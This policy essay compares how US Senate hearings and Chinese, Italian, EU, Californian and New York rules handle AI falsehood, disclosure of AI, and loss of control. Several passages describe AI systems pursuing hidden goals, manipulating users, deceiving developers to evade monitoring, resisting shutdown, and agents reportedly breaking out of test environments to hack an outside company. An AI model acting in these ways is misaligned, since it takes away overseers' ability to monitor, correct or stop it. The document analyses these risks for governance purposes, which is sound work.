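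3. A model that learns to imitate those choices may therefore learn the goals as well, much as it learns several languages from mixed text.
4. Something in a conversation can activate one of these goals, and the model then chooses words that serve it.
5. Nobody can look inside the model to find out which goals it has acquired.

Russell's main example was Sydney, which kept returning to its love for Roose even when Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes. The argument explains how the same training could produce both a manipulative chatbot and one that people cannot control. It also predicts that a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on how each conversation began.

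The third step is the weakest. A model could imitate a lovesick person's writing without wanting anything, as an actor does. A long conversation full of declarations of love also makes further declarations more probable, whether or not the model has goals. Russell was cautious about this, writing only that models may have acquired such goals. He also conceded that the language models of 2023 had no lasting memory. A goal that disappears when the conversation ends is a poor basis for a takeover, though it could still lead a model to harm the user.

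Russell's remedies combine the two framings even more closely. He wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to recall any system that breaks the rules, whether by helping terrorists build weapons or defaming a real person. The company could sell it again only after showing that it would never break the rules that way again. Russell expected the threat of recall to make companies study how their systems work, or redesign them in ways the companies could understand.

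A strict recall rule would probably have removed all the leading chatbots from the market, since no company in 2023 could guarantee that its product would never defame anyone. Russell anticipated the complaint that language models have no notion of truth and told the senators that it was "no excuse". Remedies for false statements generally do little about control, but Russell used false statements as a reason to demand it.

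### What happened to misinformation

Blumenthal's first questions were about the coming election, and he remarked that nothing focuses Congress's attention better. All three witnesses spoke at length about deception. Amodei discussed watermarks and training Claude not to produce misinformation. Bengio warned that anyone could cheaply retrain a publicly released model to behave like an internet troll. He proposed limiting social media accounts to people who had proved their identity, similar to what Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt had proposed. Russell feared that someone could feed a system everything a person had written, have it design a disinformation campaign for that person, and repeat this for a million people "before lunch". Later persuasion experiments suggest that the scale of such campaigns is more worrying than their tailoring to individuals.

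Klobuchar doubted that a small label at the end of a fake video would help, and Russell suggested a large red frame around the whole image. She also asked about callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. When she later asked about people's rights over their own name, image and voice, Bengio compared counterfeiting people with counterfeiting money and said that the penalties should be at least as high. Marcus had mentioned this analogy, which is Dennett's, ten weeks earlier in the same series of hearings. Bengio, a leading AI specialist, was recommending a philosopher's remedy, though he may have read Dennett's essay or had the same thought independently.

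Blumenthal turned to superhuman AI only in the second round. He imagined a machine that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. This combined Amodei's fear that people would use AI to make a virus with Bengio's fear that an AI might escape control. Blumenthal also said that everybody seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. But Amodei had given two or three years for the biological danger and expected truly autonomous systems to take longer. Bengio promptly said that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades.

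An observer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about AI catastrophe, planned to record a handful of quotations about existential risk from a Senate hearing but found far more than expected, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*. The surprise is some evidence that such talk was still unusual in the Senate. Anyone who reads only the selected passages will miss how much of the hearing was about elections, scams, songwriters and computer chips.

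Loss of control got much more time in July than in May, and deception remained a leading subject. The truth-focused framing narrowed, however. In May, Blumenthal had asked about drug interactions and the accuracy of chatbots. In July's first round of questions, senators asked about deepfakes, scams and propaganda, but not about chatbots that simply get facts wrong. Deliberate deception seems to have crowded out unintended error, a shift that the usual argument about extinction overlooks. The election is a likelier cause than the new witnesses, since Russell had given the senators plenty of written material on chatbots' mistakes.

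### The philosophers' turn

The 8 November hearing, on the philosophy of AI, came closest to asking non-specialist experts for their own view of AI. The witnesses were Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh; Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary in Virginia. None of them built AI systems or spoke for a company that did.

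Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, asked whether AI could destroy humanity. Vallor replied by discussing inequality and the health of democratic government. Acemoglu, who has long wanted companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, called the pursuit of general intelligence a distraction.

In a narrow sense, this looks like displacement, because Senator Johnson raised the most extreme danger and a witness used some of the limited time to talk about something else. Someone who fears loss of control could fairly complain that Johnson deserved a direct answer about whether the danger was real, and that a panel with Bengio or Russell would have given him one.

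But the subjects that gained were inequality and the concentration of power, not truth. They belong to neither framing, although critics of AI companies often mention them together with falsehood. Turning to them may also be an honest answer to a question about catastrophe, if a scholar thinks AI is most likely to ruin societies by making them unequal and badly governed. Vallor was offering a different account of how things could go badly wrong.

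Acemoglu objected to the pursuit of general intelligence because it takes money and talent away from more useful tools. His complaint is easy to confuse with the distraction argument, which objects to talk of extinction. Someone who fears superintelligence could fully agree with Acemoglu, since a company that gave up the pursuit would also be less likely to build a machine it could not control.

A stronger claim that the hearing was displacement would need evidence that senators lost interest in control afterwards, or that a bill dropped a provision on the subject. One exchange cannot show either. Johnson's question is a sign that the idea had spread beyond Blumenthal's subcommittee, because he raised it before a panel that had not come to discuss it.

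### Committees with longer lists

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, instead held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums from September to December 2023, with more than 150 guests in all. Executives such as Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg dominated coverage of the first. The later guest lists included many campaigners, union leaders, lawyers and computer scientists, but philosophers and historians seem to have been almost absent. A few scholars from other fields attended, including the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who were both at the second forum in October.

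The forums covered truth and control in separate sessions. One on elections and democracy took place on 8 November, the same day as the philosophy hearing. Bengio and Russell attended another on 6 December, which dealt with the most serious risks, including what Schumer's office called doomsday scenarios. Holding separate sessions meant the two subjects did not compete for the same meeting time, though senators still had to decide which sessions to attend and what to do afterwards. Because the meetings were private, outsiders cannot check which warnings the senators followed up.

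The UK House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology began an inquiry into AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of Oxford, told the committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. British legislators therefore heard the most extreme version of the argument about control two months before the pause letter, and before most newspapers took it up.

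The committee's interim report, published at the end of August, named 12 challenges in governing AI. Misrepresentation was third and existential risk was last, with others such as access to data, copyright and employment in between. The committee used "misrepresentation" chiefly to mean material that deliberately gives a false picture of what someone did, said or believes. That definition fits deepfakes better than a chatbot's mistaken answer about a telescope.

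The list is only weak evidence that hearing about extinction did not make these members forget about deception, because adding a twelfth item to a list is far easier than spending months drafting a twelfth clause in a bill.

### Who testified, and what they took for granted

Blumenthal's subcommittee went on to hold six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and the autumn of 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted statements into themes, usually about three lines at a time, and looked for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators adopted. Three stood out:

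- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, though they could not do so yet. Blumenthal later gave curing cancer as an example of AI's productive uses, without that qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, said that the genie was already out of the bottle. Booker had used the same image at the first hearing.
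- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses argued that heavy regulation would resemble the Chinese approach or cost the country its lead, and several senators spoke in similar terms.

Leach's account resembles the distraction argument but blames hope instead of fear. If legislators believe that AI will cure cancer, they may accept false accusations or biased decisions as minor harms. The same belief could weaken the case for control, since people who expect enormous benefits will be reluctant to slow anything down. Optimism could therefore lead legislators to discount both framings, which people overlook when they ask only which of the two has more influence.

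The transcripts support part of this. Blumenthal did drop Altman's qualification about cancer, but he also dropped the witnesses' qualifications about when superhuman AI would arrive, so he exaggerated dangers as well as benefits. He and Booker also dismissed a pause as unrealistic, and Marcus conceded the point.

Leach goes too far in writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow the technology or limit the power of the companies building it. Altman proposed a licence that the government could take away, and Blumenthal repeatedly backed licensing, which he and Hawley soon put into a joint framework for legislation. Under such a scheme, a company without a licence could not release its model, though Altman may not have been sincere and the agency might not have been strict. The senators also heard an objection to the idea that the technology's advance was inevitable.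 When Booker said that nobody could put the genie back, Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles", including machines that improve themselves.

The subcommittee also seems to have given current harms considerable attention. Of its six hearings, the fourth was about the future of journalism and the fifth about election deepfakes. Both took place in 2024, after the senators had heard about rogue AI and engineered viruses, so fear of losing control of AI does not appear to have pushed deception off the agenda.

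Leach picked out representative statements rather than counting how often each assumption occurred. A single researcher chose the themes, guided by theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe. This is a reasonable way to discover an assumption but a poor way to measure how common it was. It is also a poor way to show that industry witnesses introduced the assumption, since senators may have believed in American technological leadership long before Dally testified.

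The study is inconsistent about who testified. Leach reports in one place that 21 people did, and in another that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants. The appendix names 21 people. Leaving out any one of the six hearings would give 17 or 18, so a missing hearing does not explain the smaller figure. The industry's share depends on how one reads the labels in the appendix:

| Whom one counts as the technology industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
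|---|---|---|
| People with no other label | 8 | 38% |
| Also those with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also those who had formerly worked in the industry | 13 | 62% |

The widest definition of an industry witness gives a share close to ten out of 16, but it includes people the companies would probably not have chosen to speak for them. Marcus and Bengio have industry labels, as does Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the "stochastic parrots" paper and had worked at Google. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, appeared at a hearing on insiders' views. If only people who speak for a company count as industry witnesses, the technology industry had eight and the media industry had three. Publishers and broadcasters who wanted AI companies to pay for their material had quite different interests from Altman's.

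Technology companies were still the largest group, and they could also lobby senators outside the hearing room. Non-specialist experts were rare. Marcus counts, if only just, and so does Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who spoke at the third hearing. Jeff Jarvis, a professor of journalism, is a borderline case. None of the 21 witnesses was a philosopher or a historian. The scholars who had done so much to explain chatbots to newspaper readers in 2023 mostly reached this subcommittee through other people's testimony, when Marcus mentioned Dennett's manuscript or Bengio asked for penalties for counterfeiting people.

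## What laws and orders say about truth, disclosure and control

Senators who heard Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023 could take every warning seriously without ranking them. Drafting a law is harder because lawmakers have to decide who has a duty to do what. By late 2026 governments had written clauses on false output, telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and AI that escapes human control, but very few texts covered all three.

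The texts also differ in force. A statute binds companies once it takes effect. An American executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it. European laws open with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help judges interpret the articles but create no duties. An international declaration is a political promise. A danger can therefore appear prominently in a text without anyone being required to address it.

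### False output

The strictest rule on false output was in a Chinese draft that never took effect. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other content). Article 4 would have required this content to be "true and accurate" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Article 5 would have made the company offering the service responsible as the content's producer.

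Probably no company could have obeyed the draft's rule on output. The draft also required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, but Kalai and colleagues later proved that a model trained only on true sentences will still make errors. A company could therefore have followed the rule on data and still broken the rule on output.

The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, ask for effort where the draft had demanded results:

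| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate and objective | Take effective measures to improve it |
| After a forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output, correct the model and report to the regulator, with no three-month limit |
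| Penalty | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Warnings or suspension, and heavier penalties only under other laws |
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Public services only |

The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* attributes the new wording on accuracy to criticism from commentators. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports in *China's censors back down on generative AI* that Chinese AI experts had objected to the clauses on training data in particular. Under the draft, a maker would have been in breach if its chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle. Under the final text, which sets no acceptable error rate, the maker is in breach only if it failed to take effective measures.

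Article 4 also protects more than truth. Both versions require output to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that undermines the state, so an accurate account of a banned subject could still violate the article. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, cited in an AFP report (Teng, 2023), thought the earlier draft was partly meant to preserve the censors' control over online content. The final text still forbids false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. Chinese officials could enforce the measures to protect readers from invented facts or to protect the government from criticism, because the wording does not separate these aims.

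Italy dealt with false chatbot output under privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, cited inaccuracy as one of its grounds for blocking ChatGPT in March 2023. According to the English statement reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, tests had confirmed that the chatbot's information "does not always match factual circumstances". The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing, *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023), lists this ground alongside missing privacy notices and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data. The European Audiovisual Observatory also mentions that ChatGPT had no age check.

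Privacy law covers only statements about identifiable people. It could apply to a false story about a mayor's criminal record, but not to a wrong answer about a telescope.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set OpenAI nine conditions, only one of which concerned accuracy. The company had to offer people a tool for correcting false personal information in ChatGPT's output or, where the technology did not allow correction, for erasing their data. The authority was conceding that OpenAI might be unable to stop ChatGPT from repeating a particular mistake. The tool also helps only people who have already discovered a mistake about themselves. When the authority let ChatGPT return, OpenAI had promised a more visible privacy policy and a new form for opting out of training, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,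 but neither change makes ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

Accuracy then faded from the case. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI €15 million, traces the investigation to press reports about a software bug on 20 March 2023. The court that heard OpenAI's appeal, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), listed the violations behind the fine:

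- OpenAI had not told the authority about the data breach of 20 March.
- It had not proved that it identified a legal basis before training on personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the public information campaign that the authority ordered in April 2023.

False answers are not on the list. The authority had sent its files on continuing violations to the Irish regulator, and those files may have covered accuracy.

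The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its reasoning concerned only which country's regulator had the right to decide. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian regulator, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still decide on violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. Under that opinion, if a company sets up a European base while a case is pending, the case moves to the regulator in that country unless the original regulator has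 already taken a final decision.

The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mistakenly described the ruling as overturning the substance of the Italian decision, but it did so a day after the ruling, before the full reasoning became available on 28 May. Three years after the block, the case had produced no judgment on whether a chatbot breaks European privacy law when it invents a fact about someone.

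The American investigation has produced even less in public. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent to OpenAI. The FTC was investigating whether the company had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked what OpenAI had done about the risk of false or disparaging statements about real people, and what it knew about how well users understood its products' accuracy.

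Such a demand requires a company to answer but does not accuse it of wrongdoing. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI misled consumers, for instance by overstating ChatGPT's reliability. Alternatively, it could show that OpenAI caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Someone like Jonathan Turley could not have avoided the injury, because another person typed the question. By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently announced neither charges nor a settlement.

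The most explicit American rule on truthfulness had little to do with the incidents of 2023. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

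Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane could have endorsed the order's clause on uncertainty, since they had complained that chatbots answered everything with the same fluency. But the order's examples of untruth include a model that drew historical figures, such as the Pope and America's founders, with a different race or sex, and it doesn't mention invented court cases. The order criticizes developers for steering models too much, whereas the complaint about hallucination is that developers can't steer them enough.

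The order remains in force, but it covers only what the government buys. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had worried about who would decide the truth on contested questions. Under this order, the government decides as a customer. Another order, from December 2025, uses truth as an argument for fewer rules on AI. It told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" would conflict with the federal ban on deception.

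The EU's AI Act does not generally require chatbots to be accurate. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. This requirement does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

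### Disclosure

A duty to disclose that a machine was involved is much easier to write than a duty to be accurate. The company normally knows whether a machine was involved, and nobody has to settle what is true about Boris Johnson or the James Webb telescope.

Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed the simplest disclosure rule in June 2023. His AI Disclosure Act would have required everything produced by generative AI to carry a fixed one-sentence disclaimer saying so, however harmless the content. The more detailed AI Labeling Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced the following month, would have required a visible notice and hidden data recording which tool had made the material and when. It would also have required chatbots to tell users that they were AI. Kennedy had raised human extinction at the May hearing, but the bill contained nothing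 about control. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Europe did pass a disclosure law. Article 50 of the AI Act contains four main duties that bear on counterfeit persons and counterfeit material:

- Companies must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.
- Companies must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect.
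- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the material is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire.
- Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus extended the deadline for the marking duty alone to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) wrongly lists failing to inform users among the practices that the Act prohibits outright. Those practices are in Article 5 and carry fines of up to 7% of turnover, whereas the owner of an undisclosed chatbot can make it legal by adding a notice.

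The property company in the earlier example uses a language model to post comments about a local tax under a made-up name. If the model replies to residents by itself, the company that built the commenting system should have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. If an employee reads each comment, approves it and pastes it in, the exception for human review may remove the duty to disclose, provided that the property company takes editorial responsibility. The comments would still carry hidden marks in principle, but residents would be just as deceived, because they would need software to find the marks, and marks in short pieces of text are easy to lose.

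Article 50 also does not cover manipulation by a program that everyone knows is a program. Such manipulation can fall under Article 5, which since February 2025 has banned AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that made a lonely user dependent might be banned under this article. A prosecutor would have to show both the harm and a technique that changed the user's decisions, and it is often unclear whether an app is using such a technique or is merely charming.

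California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates such apps. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must say clearly that it is not human. When the operator knows that the user is a minor, the app must by default repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. Operators must also have a published procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

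SB 243's required notice that a chatbot is an AI would probably have given no new information to the Belgian man who died in 2023. The law's suicide procedure, which addresses the kind of reply La Libre found in his chat logs, goes further than Yuval Noah Harari's single demand that AI identify itself. But the law falls well short of Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal, because it doesn't limit how much affection a program may show an adult. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but the legislature removed that clause.

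### Control

The shared vocabulary on control comes from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which refers to unintended "issues of control". The declaration also mentions deceptive content and lists disinformation, along with cybersecurity and biotechnology, as an area of special concern. It is not legally binding, but its signatories promised to identify risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country.

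Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats the phrase about control word for word. The recital explains "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. It covers worries about both control and truth, listing models that copy themselves or train other models alongside the spread of false content and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

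Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges companies whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, test the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Chun and colleagues say the figure was reportedly a compromise between factions that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

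Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception as a possible cause. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which is close to what Daniel Dennett and Harari feared. Ordinary false output is not one of the four risks, but an appendix lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model features that could contribute to a systemic risk. The code's main concerns therefore include a chatbot that misleads an electorate but not one that libels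 a single professor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

US President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created a category of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, public health or safety. One of its three examples of a dangerous ability was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The other two concerned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Companies had to tell the government when they were training such a model and share the results of safety tests. Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

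Section 4.5 of the same order, on synthetic content, directed the Commerce Department to study watermarks, detection software and ways of proving where material came from, and then to help write guidance for federal agencies. The order gave private companies a duty connected with control, but it did not require them to label synthetic content to protect the public from deception.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider effort to dismantle Biden's policies, which the new administration saw as barriers to innovation. The administration also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected.

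Two groups of senators meanwhile addressed the dangers of AI in documents that were not bills. The four who organised the AI Insight Forums raised the question of control in a roadmap published in May 2024, which asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, as Wasil and Durgin record. Four others, led by Mitt Romney, had proposed a framework for extreme risks, but it covered the misuse of AI for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

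China's 2024 security standard for generative AI urges caution about deceptive and self-copying models but does not specify what that caution requires. Its rules on forbidden content are more exact. It requires companies to suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

California's SB 53 contains the most precise American clauses on control. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, including by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

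Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

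The exception for tests is sensible, because otherwise researchers would have to file a report every time an experiment succeeded in making a model deceive. But it excludes much of the published evidence of deceptive models, which comes from such experiments. An agent breaking out of a test environment and hacking an outside company, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had done by December 2026, would not clearly require a report either, unless the agent also hurt someone or deceived its developer.

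SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This duty to be truthful applies only to the company's own statements, so ChatGPT could misdescribe a court case without violating it.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Chun and colleagues, writing while the bill awaited the governor's decision, called it arguably the strictest AI regulation yet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability and relies on companies to describe and follow their own plans.

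Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, though the New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has had to comply at the time of writing.

### One framework becomes two bills

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the Senate hearings, published a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023. An independent agency would license sophisticated general-purpose models and require testing before release. Companies would have to disclose their models' accuracy and limitations, tell users when they were talking to AI, and watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not claim the legal immunity that websites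 have for what their users post.

This single page covered truth, disclosure and control to some degree. Its provisions on disclosing accuracy and the right to sue applied to false output. It addressed control only implicitly, since the licence and the tests could have caught a dangerous model. It did not mention machines that escape human control, which Blumenthal had talked about at the July hearing.

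The framework never became a bill. In autumn 2025 the same two senators introduced two separate ones:

| | Framework, September 2023 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | GUARD Act, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Licences from a new agency | Compulsory tests run by the Department of Energy | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors |
| False output | Companies disclose how accurate their models are | Nothing | Chatbots may not pose as licensed professionals |
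| Disclosure | Notice to users, marks on deepfakes | Nothing | A notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes |
| Control | Not named | Names loss of control and "scheming" | Nothing |
| Heaviest penalty | Not specified | At least $1 million a day | Fines of up to $100,000 |

The Risk Evaluation Act's definition of loss of control includes a system that departs from its instructions, changes its own safety limits without permission, or undermines people's attempts to oversee it or shut it down. The Act uses "scheming" to mean that a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding its abilities or aims. Nobody could release an advanced model without taking part in the Act's tests. The Energy Department would also have to give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

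The GUARD Act responds to a different fear, that chatbots befriend children and harm them. It would make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. Both bills concern behaviour that a parent or an engineer would call dangerous. Neither addresses whether chatbots should carry labels showing how accurate they are, which was Blumenthal's first question in May 2023.

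So the two senators became much more explicit about control and stricter about counterfeit companions, but almost entirely stopped addressing ordinary falsehood. They sponsored both bills within a month, so one fear does not seem to have replaced the other. Keeping the bills separate may also help whichever has wider support, since it can pass without the other. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

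### What state committees discussed

Migineishvili and colleagues studied the reports that American states commission before they legislate. They ran 64 searches for each of the 50 states, found committees on AI in 31 of them, and analysed all 18 that had published a report. One report dates from 2020 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers counted every explicit mention of a risk, however brief, and matched it to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on 65 research documents.

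| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The 44% is eight of the 18 state reports. The committees were about as likely as researchers to discuss misinformation. No committee discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although nearly half the research documents did. Only one committee discussed the loss of human agency, which is closer to the dependence Dennett warned about than to a machine that resists shutdown.

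The comparison with research exaggerates the gap somewhat. The catalogue's documents were written to classify AI's dangers, so they include unusual dangers, while a state committee may have a few months and a brief to improve government services. One researcher did most of the matching. The share of reports that mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm is also 13% in the text but 16% in the table. The table is probably right, because three out of 18 reports is just under 17% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

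The mix of people the committees heard from may partly explain their silence about control. Of 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Across the states, the reports also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. But the university contributors could have raised the issue of control, and so could the companies, some of whose leaders had signed the extinction statement.

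The topics a committee left out of its report did not reliably predict what its state would do. None of the reports in the sample discussed AI pursuing its own goals, including California's 2023 report, but California passed SB 53, which covers control, two years later. New York's RAISE Act also covers control, and the state had published no committee report. Most of the eight states did not go on to regulate what chatbots say, even though their reports mentioned misinformation. The committees mostly recommended education about AI, risk assessments, human oversight and transparency, often without defining the terms.

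### The texts compared

The table covers the main national, state and international texts. "Indirect" means that a text does not name the problem but contains a duty that could help with it.

| Text | False output | Disclosure of AI | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, a duty to improve accuracy | Yes, labels on images and video | No | In force |
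| Italy's orders against ChatGPT (2023) | Personal data only | No | No | Block lifted in 2023; later fine annulled in 2026 |
| FTC demand to OpenAI (2023) | Yes, as questions | No | No | No announced outcome |
| US "truth-seeking" order (2025) | Yes, for federal purchases | No | No | In force |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems; also recital 110 | Yes, Article 50 | Yes, recital 110 and Article 55 | Partly in force; accuracy duty postponed |
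| EU code of practice (2025) | As a possible source of larger risks | No | Yes | Voluntary, in use |
| AI Disclosure Act (2023) | No | Yes | No | Lapsed |
| AI Labeling Act (2023) | No | Yes | No | Lapsed |
| California SB 243 (2025) | No | Yes | No | In force |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | No | A study and federal guidance | Yes | Revoked |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Disinformation and deceptive content | No | Yes | Not binding |
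| California SB 53 (2025) | No | No | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | No | No | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes, disclosure of accuracy | Yes | Indirect | Never introduced as a bill |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No | No | Yes | Not passed |
| GUARD Act (2025) | False professional credentials only | Yes | No | Not passed |

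## Whether the framings caused the policies

In April 2023 Yuval Noah Harari called for a law to make AI disclose that it is AI, and Daniel Dennett repeated the demand a few weeks later. The European Union and California both had such laws in force by late 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that either man influenced them. California had passed its first law on the subject in 2018. To credit a warning with a law, one has to know what lawmakers were already planning and who else was asking for the same thing.

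### Four degrees of influence

An expert can influence policy in at least four ways:

- **Being quoted.** An official repeats the expert's words in a speech or report.
- **Placing a problem on the agenda.** Officials start working on something they had been ignoring.
- **Supplying a remedy.** Officials adopt a proposal they did not already have.
- **Changing the enacted text.** A law contains a clause that it would otherwise lack.

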